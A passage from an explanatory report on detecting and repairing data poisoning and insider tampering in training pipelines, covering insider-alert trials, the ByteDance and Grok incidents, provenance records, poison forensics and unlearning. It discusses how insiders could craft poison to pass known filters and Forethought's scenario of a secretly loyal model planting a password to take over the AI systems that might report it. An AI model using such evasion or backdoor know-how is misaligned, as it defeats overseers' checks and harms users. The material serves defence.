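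The log has to cover the filters as well as the records, since an employee who cannot change the data may still be able to weaken the filter that cleans it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest checking for this by feeding the filter known malicious samples. If it lets them through, someone may have replaced or degraded it. The people who maintain the filter should not choose the samples, because an insider who knows them can alter the filter to catch those samples but let other malicious data through.

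A log records a change only after someone has made it, so it cannot block the change by itself. It does stop insiders who would need to hide the change afterwards, and it deters people who expect someone to read it. Investigators can use it to trace the damage, and it supplies the data for automatic alerts about staff.

### How alerts on staff activity work

To detect an insider, a program first learns what each employee normally does. Suppose a reviewer at the mail provider changes 400 labels on an average day, with a standard deviation of 50. If she changes 700 one day, she is six standard deviations above her average, and the program raises an alert. The program can also compare her with colleagues who do the same job. But these counts look normal if she changes her usual 400 labels and deliberately gets 40 wrong.

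Alerts about insiders, like alerts about poisoned records, have low precision because real cases are rare. If one of 5,000 employees tampers with data on five days of the year, a detector that flags him on all five days but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other employees each day gives five real alerts and about 1,250 false ones over 250 working days.

Researchers at the University of Oxford tried such a detector in three multinational companies, working with each for about six months. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022), in *Insider-threat detection*, describe a tool that raises alerts in three situations:

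- **Someone breaks a fixed rule.** For example, one username connects from two distant places at the same time. The researchers took some of the patterns from a study of 80 real insider cases.
- **Someone departs from their own routine.** The tool learns each employee's habits over 30 or 60 days, using principal component analysis, the technique behind the Abilene traffic detector. It rates a deviation of one to three standard deviations as medium severity and anything larger as high.
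- **Someone's alerts form an unusual pattern.** An insider who knows the thresholds may stay just under them for days, so the tool also looks for people whose minor alerts pile up.

The table leaves out the fixed rules and gives the alerts of the other two kinds.

| Company | Users | Alerts per day | What the company's analysts could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (IT services) | 4,330 | 356 | No alert linked to an insider attack |
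| B (energy), all measures | 19,786 | 3,713 | – |
| B, only measures aimed at staged attacks | 19,786 | 378 | One of eight staged insiders |
| C (energy) | 33,542 | 2,350 | Nothing, because privacy concerns kept analysts from giving feedback |

Company A's daily alert total comes from 27 measures on each of 4,330 people, or about 117,000 comparisons a day, so one alert per 330 comparisons is enough to produce it. Over 70 days, three quarters of the users triggered at least one alert. Fixed rules added 73 alerts a day. One of these involved an employee who had decrypted more than 35,000 files, which the company's analysts had not noticed. They found that he had been copying non-sensitive files to other drives for legitimate reasons. The analysts still considered the alerts useful for deciding what to look at.

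Company B provided the only real test of detection. Its staff had imitated eight insider attacks of kinds the company had seen before, while otherwise appearing to work normally. The tool found one. The other seven should not be counted as misses, because their logs were absent from the data or fell inside the training period, when the tool was still learning what was normal. Training would also be a problem in a real deployment, since the activity of an insider who is already at work when monitoring begins becomes part of the baseline.

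The one insider it found had five high-severity alerts in a single day, and nobody else had more than two. If five of the 21,584 alerts from the targeted measures were real, the precision was about 0.02%. Even so, an analyst who ranked people by severe alerts per day would have seen him first. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the researchers designed those measures with the staged attacks in mind.

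Thresholds did not transfer well between companies. Rules based on company A's produced far more alerts at company C, even after the researchers raised the limits, because company C's employees sent so many large emails. Erola and colleagues conclude that about 300 alerts a day is reasonable for an organisation with more than 20,000 employees. At ten minutes per alert, checking them would take 50 hours of work a day.

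### Results on synthetic data

Most published detectors have never been tested on a real company's logs. Researchers often use the CERT datasets, in which the employees, their daily activity and the few attacks are all invented. *A Machine Learning Based Framework for User-Centered Insider Threat Detection* (Le, 2021) reports high detection rates at very low false positive rates on public datasets, including CERT. Such results are useful for comparing algorithms because the attackers are known, but they are weaker evidence of how a detector would perform in a real company. Erola and colleagues had found a threshold of three standard deviations sufficient on synthetic data, but they had to raise it for real employees, who deviated from their routines much more.

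Neither study tested changes to training data. Le analyses CERT scenarios of data theft, intellectual property theft and IT sabotage. The Oxford tool used records of email, USB drive use and file access, along with alerts from security products. A reviewer who mislabels messages or an engineer who adds a few hundred records to a dataset appears to be doing normal work, unlike an employee who copies 10,000 files to a USB drive, which most colleagues never do.

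A detector built on the training pipeline's own logs might do better, because far fewer people can write to the pipeline and each action has a clear purpose, though this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. It could flag an engineer who edits labels for the first time, or a change to a filter shortly before a large delivery of data. To catch a reviewer's wrong labels, comparing her decisions with a second reviewer's would probably reveal more than counting them.

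### The ByteDance intern

In November 2024 ByteDance was suing a former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court. The company alleged that he had tampered with code that June and July to disrupt a research team's model training, because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology, and said its official projects were unaffected.

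The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites Bloomberg for this, whose reporters saw the ruling. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Tian admits shutting down another intern's programs. He says he did it about five times in ten days, to free computing power for other researchers, and that it was wrong. Former colleagues give a very different account in a technical report they published in October 2026. According to the summary in Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the sabotage began in March 2024 and continued until they caught him on 30 July. They say his directory held scripts that reversed the training program's corrections to the model, imitated hardware faults and falsified timestamps to mislead an audit. Tian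 had not answered these allegations when Huxiu published its article. iFeng found that two of the three named witnesses were joint first authors of one of the affected projects, so the report probably comes from the team, but this does not confirm each allegation.

It is established that an intern interfered with other people's training runs. Stopping a program wastes time and money but does not poison a model. Reversing the model's corrections would be poisoning, because it corrupts the training process, but no court has found that he did this, and nobody has established that he changed any training data.

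Even on Tian's own account, one intern could stop a colleague's work without anyone's approval. Narrower access rights would have prevented that. If his former colleagues are right, the team also spent more than four months looking for the cause of failures that resembled hardware trouble. A log of code changes that he could not edit would probably have shortened that search, and false timestamps would not have helped him. One of the affected projects, an image generator called LlamaGen, read prepared text data from a server the whole group shared. If anyone had altered those files, a hash check before each run would have revealed the change.

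The law also appears to be an uncertain deterrent. The court awarded ByteDance a sixteenth of the damages it had asked for. Banerjee and Aarne point out that it is unclear whether the main US computer fraud law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave him.

### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In a statement, most of which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company said that the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

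xAI already had a rule that staff must review such changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that this process "was circumvented in this incident". xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* notes. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both explanations are true, the control failed twice in about three months.

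This was not poisoning either, because a system prompt is part of the model's input, not its training data. xAI could undo the change by restoring the old text. The effects of poisoned training data would have been much harder to undo.

In both cases, a review rule would give little protection if someone could put a change into service without the review. xAI promised further checks to prevent this and began publishing Grok's prompts. Outsiders can then notice a strange instruction, if the published text is the one in use. A company cannot publish private training data for outsiders to check in the same way.

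### Insiders who plant hidden loyalties

Two analyses from 2026 consider a much more ambitious insider, who wants a model that secretly works for him, or for a government that has recruited him, while it appears to serve everyone else normally. Both call this a secret loyalty. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes the worst case, in which AI systems do nearly all AI research and a disloyal model passes its loyalty to its successors by tampering with their training. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

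Banerjee and Aarne explain that the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves towards users, rely mostly on private data, so tampering with them usually requires inside access. They also suspect that companies check this data less strictly because those companies expect attacks to come from the public web. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and foreign governments as the most likely.

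They are pessimistic about catching the poison with filters because an attacker can compensate by supplying more of it. Their calculation assumes that a company trains a model on 100 trillion tokens, that 250 poisoned documents of about 1,150 tokens each are enough for a backdoor, and that a filter removes 99.9% of the poison. The attacker must then supply about 250,000 documents for 250 to survive. These contain roughly 287 million tokens, or only 0.0003% of the data. If the filter removes 99%, 25,000 documents are enough.

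The calculation depends on the 250-document result holding for models hundreds of times larger than any in that experiment, which is unknown. It also depends on the filter missing poisoned documents at random. An insider who has read the filter's code could write 250 documents that all pass, instead of submitting 250,000. This is a strong argument for limiting who can see the filters.

Because filters are unreliable, Banerjee and Aarne want companies to record where all their data came from, including the address and collection time of each web page and the model that wrote any AI-generated text. Recording the model matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's harmless-looking output when both derive from the same base model. Phantom Transfer worked even between models from different companies, so the record should cover every model that supplies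 training text. Banerjee and Aarne would also treat purchased data with extra suspicion until suppliers can prove who handled it.

A Forethought note compares three levels of protection. Under Plan A, the highest, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, and audits the finished model. Plan B lacks the record of training data. Plan C lacks both the record and the protection against swapping, and the note's author suspects that the leading AI companies are now at this level.

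Under Plan C, the insider doesn't need to poison any data, because he can train a disloyal model separately and replace the real one with it. Under Plan B, he can add training examples that appear in no record, and the auditors may have to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Under Plan A, the defenders have every example the model learned from and can search them before and after training. Forethought concludes that Plan A is the only sensible long-term solution, but expects companies to settle for Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

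A complete record helps only if someone can recognise the poison in it, and the informed filters in the Phantom Transfer experiments mostly failed to detect it. Forethought partly anticipates this problem. It suggests that an insider with access to a half-trained model might be able to design innocent-looking data for that model, and that companies should therefore examine data created during training with particular care. It also suggests hiding details of the filters from possible attackers.

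Neither analysis tests its proposals, and Forethought calls its own a rough research note. The claim about Plan C is also a guess. But the recommendation to track all training data holds even if secret loyalties turn out to be infeasible, because the same record would expose an engineer at the mail provider who added unapproved messages to plant an ordinary backdoor.

### Software agents with write access

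Software agents need the same limits as employees. Programs have always had accounts in training pipelines, for tasks such as copying the day's records into a database, and AI agents now write code and prepare data there too. The NSA guidance's definition of data integrity already covers unexpected changes by a "person or NPE" (non-person entity).

Each agent should have its own account. If it works through an engineer's account, it has all of the engineer's permissions, and no one can tell from the log which of them made a change. It should have only the permissions its task requires, with a daily cap on the number of records it can alter. It should not be able to approve its own work or edit the log.

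A second agent is a poor substitute for a second person, especially if both agents run on the same model, because a flaw or backdoor in that model affects both the agent that writes a change and the agent that reviews it. Forethought describes an attacker who plants a password that removes a model's safeguards, then uses it to take over the AI systems that might have reported him. A human should therefore give final approval for changes to training data, filters and releases. This could slow work considerably. If agents submit 300 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, people would spend 25 hours a day on reviews. The provider would have to restrict the rule to changes that affect what the model learns, or limit how many changes the agents submit.

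### Privacy, cost and slower work

Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of these measures impose "productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them. A small team can bear the extra work. If the mail provider's staff make 20 important changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take three hours and 20 minutes a day. The delay may be a bigger problem than the time spent reviewing. If a new kind of spam appears at night and the second approver is asleep, customers receive it until morning. The provider could let a single engineer restore a previously approved model or rule, since that introduces nothing new, and keep the two-person requirement for everything else.

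Storage is cheap for the mail provider, because a million 50-kilobyte messages a night come to about 18 terabytes a year. But for very large models, Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving the parameters and data used at every training step would create a serious bottleneck.

Permanent records can also conflict with privacy. The NSA acknowledges that a company may need to delete old material from an append-only database, and a mail provider has a particular duty to delete customers' messages. The provider can store the messages separately and put only their hashes in the permanent log. The log still shows who changed which record and when, but nobody can recover what a deleted message said.

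Monitoring staff is harder, both legally and practically. Before the Oxford trials could begin, the companies had to explain them to their human resources departments and the employees' union, promise that nobody would be under investigation, and deal with privacy laws that delayed access to the data. One company's security contractor wanted payment for access to the company's data. Because of restrictions on personal data, the tool could not compare employees with similar jobs. Many logs recorded a computer's address but not who was using it.

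These costs are hard to justify for protection against poisoning. General monitoring covers everyone's email and files, and in the Oxford trials it confirmed one staged insider among hundreds or thousands of alerts a day. Narrow rights, second approvals, signed datasets and a protected log affect only the people who work on the training pipeline, and record only what they do to data, code and models. The mail provider should put these controls in place first, and add alerts on staff activity only where the pipeline's log points to something specific to detect.

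## Tracing an alert and repairing the system

An alert shows only that a metric has crossed a threshold. To find the cause and undo the damage, staff have to combine the suspicious items that filters set aside, the telemetry, and the logs of who supplied or changed what. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask in advance whether a team could trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset, isolate the bad data, and roll back to an earlier model for retraining.

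### One incident at the mail provider

Suppose that customers move about 20,000 messages a day out of the spam folder, with a standard deviation of 1,500. On Thursday they move 29,000, six standard deviations above the average, and a program raises an alert before that night's training. Staff stop the training run and investigate. Each night's training starts from the previous night's model, so poisoned data from one day carries over into later models.

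| Step | What staff find or do | Record they need | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the batches | Three batches from the early morning contain nearly all the extra rescues | Counts and arrival times per batch | They have a million records to search |
| Find the suppliers | 600 new accounts sent 14 reports each, all about messages with the same odd footer | The account behind each report | They see the footer but miss whatever else those accounts reported |
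| Find the approval | On Tuesday an engineer switched off a rule that held back reports from new accounts, and a colleague approved it | A change log that staff cannot edit | They remove the bad reports, and more arrive the next day |
| Find the models | The same accounts sent 1,000 reports on Tuesday and 2,500 on Wednesday | Lineage from each record to each model | They go back one night, to a model that is also poisoned |
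| Quarantine | They take all 11,900 reports out of the training data but keep them | Unaltered copies of the reports | They destroy evidence and cannot restore genuine reports |
| Return to an earlier model | They put Monday night's model back into service | Stored models with hashes and test results | The poisoned filter keeps running until a new one is ready |
| Retrain | They train again on the data from Tuesday to Thursday, without the 11,900 reports | Each day's dataset, code and settings | They cannot tell whether a difference comes from the repair or from something else |

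Staff could easily get the fourth step wrong. Tuesday and Wednesday each had fewer than 4,500 extra reports, or three standard deviations, so neither day raised an alert. Someone who looked only at the telemetry would blame Thursday's data and leave in service Wednesday's model, which had been trained on 3,500 of the attacker's reports.

Staff also need to know whether the engineer was helping the attacker. The quarantine store contains 900 similar reports that the old rule held back in the week before she changed it, so the attack had already begun. In her request for the change, she complained that the rule was blocking genuine new customers. A mistake is therefore the most likely explanation, though staff should still check that she made the change herself, rather than someone using her stolen password. Staff could not have known that the attack came first if the rule had deleted reports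 instead of storing them.

Bursztein recommends developing and testing such a response before it is needed, including a way to delay or halt processing while staff debug a classifier and a list of people to call. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from abuse is responsible for it. Google has often seen attackers promote other people's legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished. Even if the odd footer belongs to a real company, that doesn't prove the company sent the reports.

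### Poisoning, drift, a broken feed or a mistake

Legitimate drift usually involves many long-standing accounts and has a cause outside the company. For example, a large shop redesigns its newsletter, the spam filter starts blocking it, and thousands of long-time customers mark it as not spam. Errors from a broken data feed tend to start at an exact minute, often just after a software update, and to affect fields unrelated to the label, such as dates. A staff mistake appears in the change log, and the figures return to normal when someone reverses the change.

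Poisoned reports more often come from accounts that share a sign-up date, a network or a schedule, and they push the labels in a direction that would benefit someone. But an attacker can buy old accounts, and a new office also produces many new accounts on one network. The causes can also overlap, as in the incident above, where a mistake let an attack through.

Staff can train the filter with and without the suspicious reports and compare how the two versions classify mail that contains the footer. This shows whether the reports changed the model, but not why anyone sent them. Honest mislabels can do the same damage as malicious ones, so staff have to look for evidence of intent in the accounts and logs.

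### Setting the severity

In 2019 Marshall and colleagues rated targeted poisoning "Critical" and indiscriminate poisoning "Important". They compared targeted poisoning to a computer on which an intruder remains hidden, and indiscriminate poisoning to an attack that makes a valuable service unavailable. Their triage supplement (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) covers only deliberate acts, so it doesn't rate a broken data feed, even one that does as much harm.

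Microsoft announced a newer severity table in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). As of November 2024, the company rated poisoning Critical if the model affected other users and Low if it affected only the attacker. Poisoning a shared mail filter would therefore be Critical, while poisoning a filter that sorts only the attacker's own mail would be Low. In April 2025 Microsoft still offered $500 to $30,000 for reports of serious AI flaws, including model manipulation, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is paying out some huge rewards for spotting AI security issues*. A later version of the table omits poisoning without explanation.

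During a live incident, asking who is affected is more useful than applying the 2019 distinction, because on the first night staff cannot know whether the footer is a backdoor trigger or part of a clumsy attempt to weaken the whole filter. The provider could treat the incident as Critical at first and lower the rating once the poisoned model is out of service, the attacker has no remaining access, and staff have ruled out an insider.

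### From a wrong output back to the training data

An investigation can also start with a customer's complaint, weeks after training, when no batch looks suspicious. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to work backwards from one wrong output. It needs the model, all its training data, and the input *x* that the model wrongly gave the label *y*:

1. For each training record, estimate how the last layer of the model would change if the model had learned nothing from that record.
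2. Split the records into two clusters according to these estimates.
3. Make the model "forget" one cluster with a short round of extra training. This pushes its answers on that cluster towards equal probabilities for every label and preserves its answers on the rest.
4. Compare the model's loss on the wrong output before and after. The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in the attacker's label. The cluster counts as innocent if

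   ℓ(after forgetting, *x*, *y*) ≤ ℓ(before, *x*, *y*)

5. Set the innocent cluster aside and repeat with the remaining records until no more innocent clusters split off.

In one test, the loss started at 0.09. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered it to 0.02, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91.

Shan and colleagues also tried tracing with existing detectors. The table compares their method with spectral signatures, which scores records by the model's internal representations of them. Precision and recall measure how well each method finds poisoned records.

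| Attack | Training records | Poison forensics: precision / recall | Time on one graphics processor | Spectral signatures: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on small photographs | 50,000 | 99.5% / 98.9% | 11 minutes | 95.3% / 92.4% |
| Optimised trigger on faces | 2.6 million | 99.8% / 99.9% | 209 minutes | 93.1% / 89.8% |
| Real glasses as a trigger on faces | 762 | 99.5% / 97.1% | 2 minutes | 43.2% / 67.4% |
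| Clean-label backdoor in a malware detector | 600,000 | 99.2% / 98.2% | 58 minutes | 2.1% / 15.1% |

Influence functions, an older way to estimate how much each record contributed to an output, had precision and recall below 69% on the first attack. On 1.3 million images, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four processors.

The poisoned records that the method missed were mostly ineffective. In the glasses experiment, removing those records before training lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned records lowered it by 1.02%.

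Attackers who tried to hide from the method mostly weakened their attacks. In one test, they made poisoned face images resemble clean ones in the space where the method clusters data. The attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, but the method's precision fell only to 95.9%. Even when attackers poisoned half the data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

The method can also help with triage. If forgetting either cluster weakens the wrong output in the first round, the method treats the error as something other than poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary errors, and the method attributed none of them to poisoning.

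These results are strong, but the main backdoor tests used a poisoned share of 10%, a thousand times the share in the example of 100 bad messages in a million. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs a wrong output so that the method traces it to an innocent supplier. They want a person to confirm any accusation using reliable records of where the data came from. The method also cannot start until someone has noticed a wrong output, so it does nothing about a backdoor that nobody has used.

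*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to systems in which many participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. To trace an attack later, the server must save intermediate models and the participants' updates during training. The paper's 2024 version reports that Shan and colleagues' method performs worse on unbalanced training data. That could be a problem for the mail provider, because only a small part of its mail is in the less common languages.

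### Tracing in language models

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested tracing on 5,000 instructions for fine-tuning language models, 5% of them poisoned so that the prefix "TY" changed the sentiment of the answer. Methods that compare records by their gradients, meaning the changes each record would make to the model's parameters, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method using the model's internal representations identified the poison with nearly 100% precision.

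Many companies do not keep gradients from training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CodeTracer, which needs only the fine-tuning files and one report of a malicious code suggestion. A language model first writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour. A search program then finds files containing similar code, and the language model judges whether each one does the same unsafe thing. The tests usually placed 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, a much more realistic share than 10%. With so few poisoned files, even a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 80 clean files alongside at most 20 poisoned ones.

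Gao and colleagues report high accuracy against ten attacks, including two designed to evade CodeTracer. They assume that users report problems honestly, so they do not account for false flags. The method also depends on the poison resembling the bad output, so it would probably fail on Phantom Transfer, where training on answers such as "59°" made a model express admiration for Ronald Reagan.

Gradients can help link a model's harmful behaviour to training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely each one's gradient matched the gradients of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of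 the time in one model and 60.4% in another, compared with 50% by chance.

The method is fast because it computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. It processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. But even the better result is too weak for searching a whole dataset. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean records would catch only about 22% of the bad ones, and if poison were rare, nearly all the alerts would be false. The scores would be more useful for ranking a few thousand records already traced through the logs to a suspicious supplier.

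### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Speed | What it requires | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | Minutes | A stored model older than the first poison | Ignorance of recent spam |
| Full retraining | As long as the original training | Identification of all the poison | The effect of any poison nobody found |
| Further training on clean data | A fraction of the original time | Enough data that the team trusts | Targeted poisoning and backdoors |
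| Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen records | A fraction of the original time | At least some of the poisoned records | Varies with the method and the attack |

The mail provider can restore Monday's model within minutes and retrain the same night. Its main risk is having no saved model from before the attack. If it keeps only the last seven and the attack began three weeks ago, all seven may be poisoned. For a large language model, retraining can take months, so faster repairs are much more attractive.

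Full retraining is the usual standard for judging other repairs, but it fails if the investigation was incomplete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, then retrained after removing only some of the manipulated records. The harm returned even when they had removed 80% of them. If the mail provider found 80% of its 11,900 bad reports, the other 2,380 would still be used to train the new model.

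### Does unlearning remove poison?

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods in the best case, where it is known exactly which records were poisoned. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing needed for the original training. The methods were tested on an image classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs and on GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on film reviews.

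The table gives the image classifier's accuracy after indiscriminate poisoning and ten passes of repair.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, in which the original model acts as a teacher | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses the updates from the poisoned records | 10% | 10% |
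| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training recovered most of the lost accuracy, while gradient ascent left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. But further training typically failed against targeted poisoning, even though overall accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained model. No method removed every kind of poison, and methods that worked on one model did not work as well on the other. Gradient ascent, for example, reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

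Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poisoning is hard to undo. Poisoned records move a model's parameters further than the same number of clean records do, so reversing the change takes more steps than the computing limit allows. They also move the parameters in a direction nearly at right angles to the updates from clean data, so more clean training does little to reverse the change. Experiments on simple linear models support both explanations, but nobody has shown that they hold for whole neural networks.

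The usual test of unlearning was also misleading. It checks whether someone can tell from the model's loss that a record was in the training set, and most of the methods did well on it. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues added known random noise to some training records, the repaired model still showed traces of that noise with every method.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports a more encouraging result for selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the parameters that matter much more for the chosen records than for the rest. SSD removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. It was also one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, but it did not remove the effects of their poison even with all of it identified. The type of attack probably explains the difference. The simple backdoor used a visible patch and wrong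 labels, while the targeted attack on the image classifier spread slight changes over correctly labelled images.

SSD can also damage a model's normal performance. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version of SSD that resists outliers and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%, again with only part of the poison identified. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find the poison before unlearning it.

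Later tests have not overturned the negative result. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on wrong labels and backdoors, with all the poisoned data identified, and found that their success varied greatly with the attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 wrongly labelled images but not with 5,000.

An attacker can also slow down the repair. Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but their running time depends on the data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users can submit records designed to slow such a method down and then ask the company to delete them, which can make the method no faster than retraining.

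After any repair, a team should test the model with the original attack. The mail provider can take the odd footer from its quarantined messages, add it to known spam messages, and check that both Monday's model and the retrained one still block them.

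## How much protection several layers add

The mail provider checks records before training, tracks daily totals, tests each new filter and limits what staff can change. A poisoning attempt has to get past all of these, so it is tempting to multiply their miss rates. Suppose that three layers each miss 20% of attacks. If a miss by one layer makes a miss by the others no more likely, the share that gets past all three is

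0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses are attacks that no layer can detect. These make up 10% of all attacks, and all of them get through. Of the other 90%, each layer misses one in nine, so the total is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101, or 10.1%

Each layer detects the same share of attacks as before, but more than twelve times as many attacks succeed. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower the attack success rate only to 10.0%. A layer that caught half of the hidden attacks and nothing else would lower it to 5.1%, even though that layer would detect only 5% of all attacks.

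The second calculation is closer to what engineers usually find. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) write in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that claims of independent failure are rarely, if ever, correct. In the experiments they draw on, programmers wrote several versions of the same software. The versions often failed together, although a combination was still more reliable on average than a single version. Any influence that two systems share tends to link their failures, even if they share only their inputs. Poisoned records that look ordinary are one such influence, because every detector that looks for unusual records has difficulty catching them.

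Layers that tend to miss different attacks protect better than layers that fail independently. If two layers each missed 20% of attacks but never the same ones, no attack would get past both. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

They also argue that probabilities can be used for deliberate attacks because a system's owner cannot know what attackers will do. But they note that attackers who discover a hole may exploit it intensively. The 10.1% above describes a mixture of attackers who don't know the defences. An insider who knows which attacks no layer detects can choose only those, and will nearly always succeed.

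### False alarms add up

If any layer can raise an alert, the team receives every layer's false alarms. Suppose each layer wrongly flags 1% of clean records, and 100 of the provider's million nightly records are poisoned. The table compares three rules for acting on the alerts. For the last two columns, suppose also that half of each layer's misses and half of its false alarms are on records that all three layers get wrong.

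| Flag a record if | Poison caught, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Poison caught, half of errors shared | False alarms, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer flags it | 99 of 100 | 29,698 | 90 of 100 | 19,900 |
| At least two layers flag it | 90 of 100 | 298 | 87 of 100 | 5,075 |
| All three layers flag it | 51 of 100 | 1 | 63 of 100 | 5,000 |

If the layers' errors are independent, requiring two layers to flag a record catches more poison than a single layer and raises 298 false alarms instead of 10,000. Most of that advantage disappears if the layers all flag the same legitimate but unusual mail, such as messages in a less common language. The rule also works only for layers that check individual records. It can't combine an alert on a daily total with an alert on an engineer's edits, because the two alerts have no record in common.

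*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how often four defences interfere with ordinary use when nobody is attacking. It tested AI agents that store facts from conversations and look them up later, so the defences protected the agents' memory, not their training data. Two defences never raised an alarm on 750 turns of ordinary conversation, each run three times. A third blocked 0.4% of the turns. The fourth judged memories each time the agent retrieved them and dropped 2.2%. Because the agent retrieved ten memories per question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 drops found a good reason for only two.

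Running all four defences added 4.5% to the computing required, the sum of what the two active ones needed separately. The experiment detected no loss of accuracy, though it was too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Filters for training data can be much more wasteful. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, observes that some existing methods tend to discard large volumes of clean data when removing poisoned data.

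### Three filters on a malware feed

Security companies retrain malware detectors on a continuous feed of new files, much as the mail provider retrains its filter. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tested three filters on such a feed. The attacker took malware and added imports (entries in the list of outside functions a program uses), sections (blocks of data), or both, copied from harmless programs. The malware still worked. If the pipeline labelled it harmless, the next detector would learn to associate malicious features with harmless files.

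Each filter was a model trained on different features of a file. A file entered the training data only if all three models agreed on it.

| Filter | Share of the strongest attack caught | Harmless test files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of byte values | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Text strings and libraries | 18.4% | 7.6% |
| File structure | 94.2% | 4.8% |
| Any of the three | 95.6% | Not given |

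If the filters' misses were independent, together they would have caught

1 − (0.750 × 0.816 × 0.058) = 0.965, or about 96.5%

The actual 95.6% is only slightly below that, but the structural filter alone caught 94.2% of the poisoned files. The other two caught about a quarter of the files it missed, compared with the 39% expected if the filters were independent. The byte filter was barely better than chance, flagging 25.0% of poisoned files and 17.6% of harmless ones.

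The combination also rejected 15.5% of the clean data. Dolejš and colleagues do not report how much the structural filter would have rejected alone, but its low false positive rate suggests it would have been far less. A company that can't spare the data might reasonably use only that filter and accept a catch rate 1.4 percentage points lower.

The 95.6% applies only to the strongest manipulation, which added eight imports and eight sections but was not the most harmful. The table shows how poisoned files affected the detector when they entered its training data labelled as harmless.

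| Training data | Poisoned share | Recall (malware caught) | False positive rate | AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.947 | 3.2% | 0.992 | 0.60 |
| Two added imports | 2.9% | 0.860 | 0.9% | 0.992 | 0.79 |
| Eight imports and eight sections | 6.7% | 0.931 | 2.0% | 0.992 | 0.70 |

The mildest manipulation did the most harm and used less than half as many poisoned files. Dolejš and colleagues say the structural filter can easily detect added imports, but they give no catch rate for this version, so the study does not show how well the filters stop the most harmful attack.

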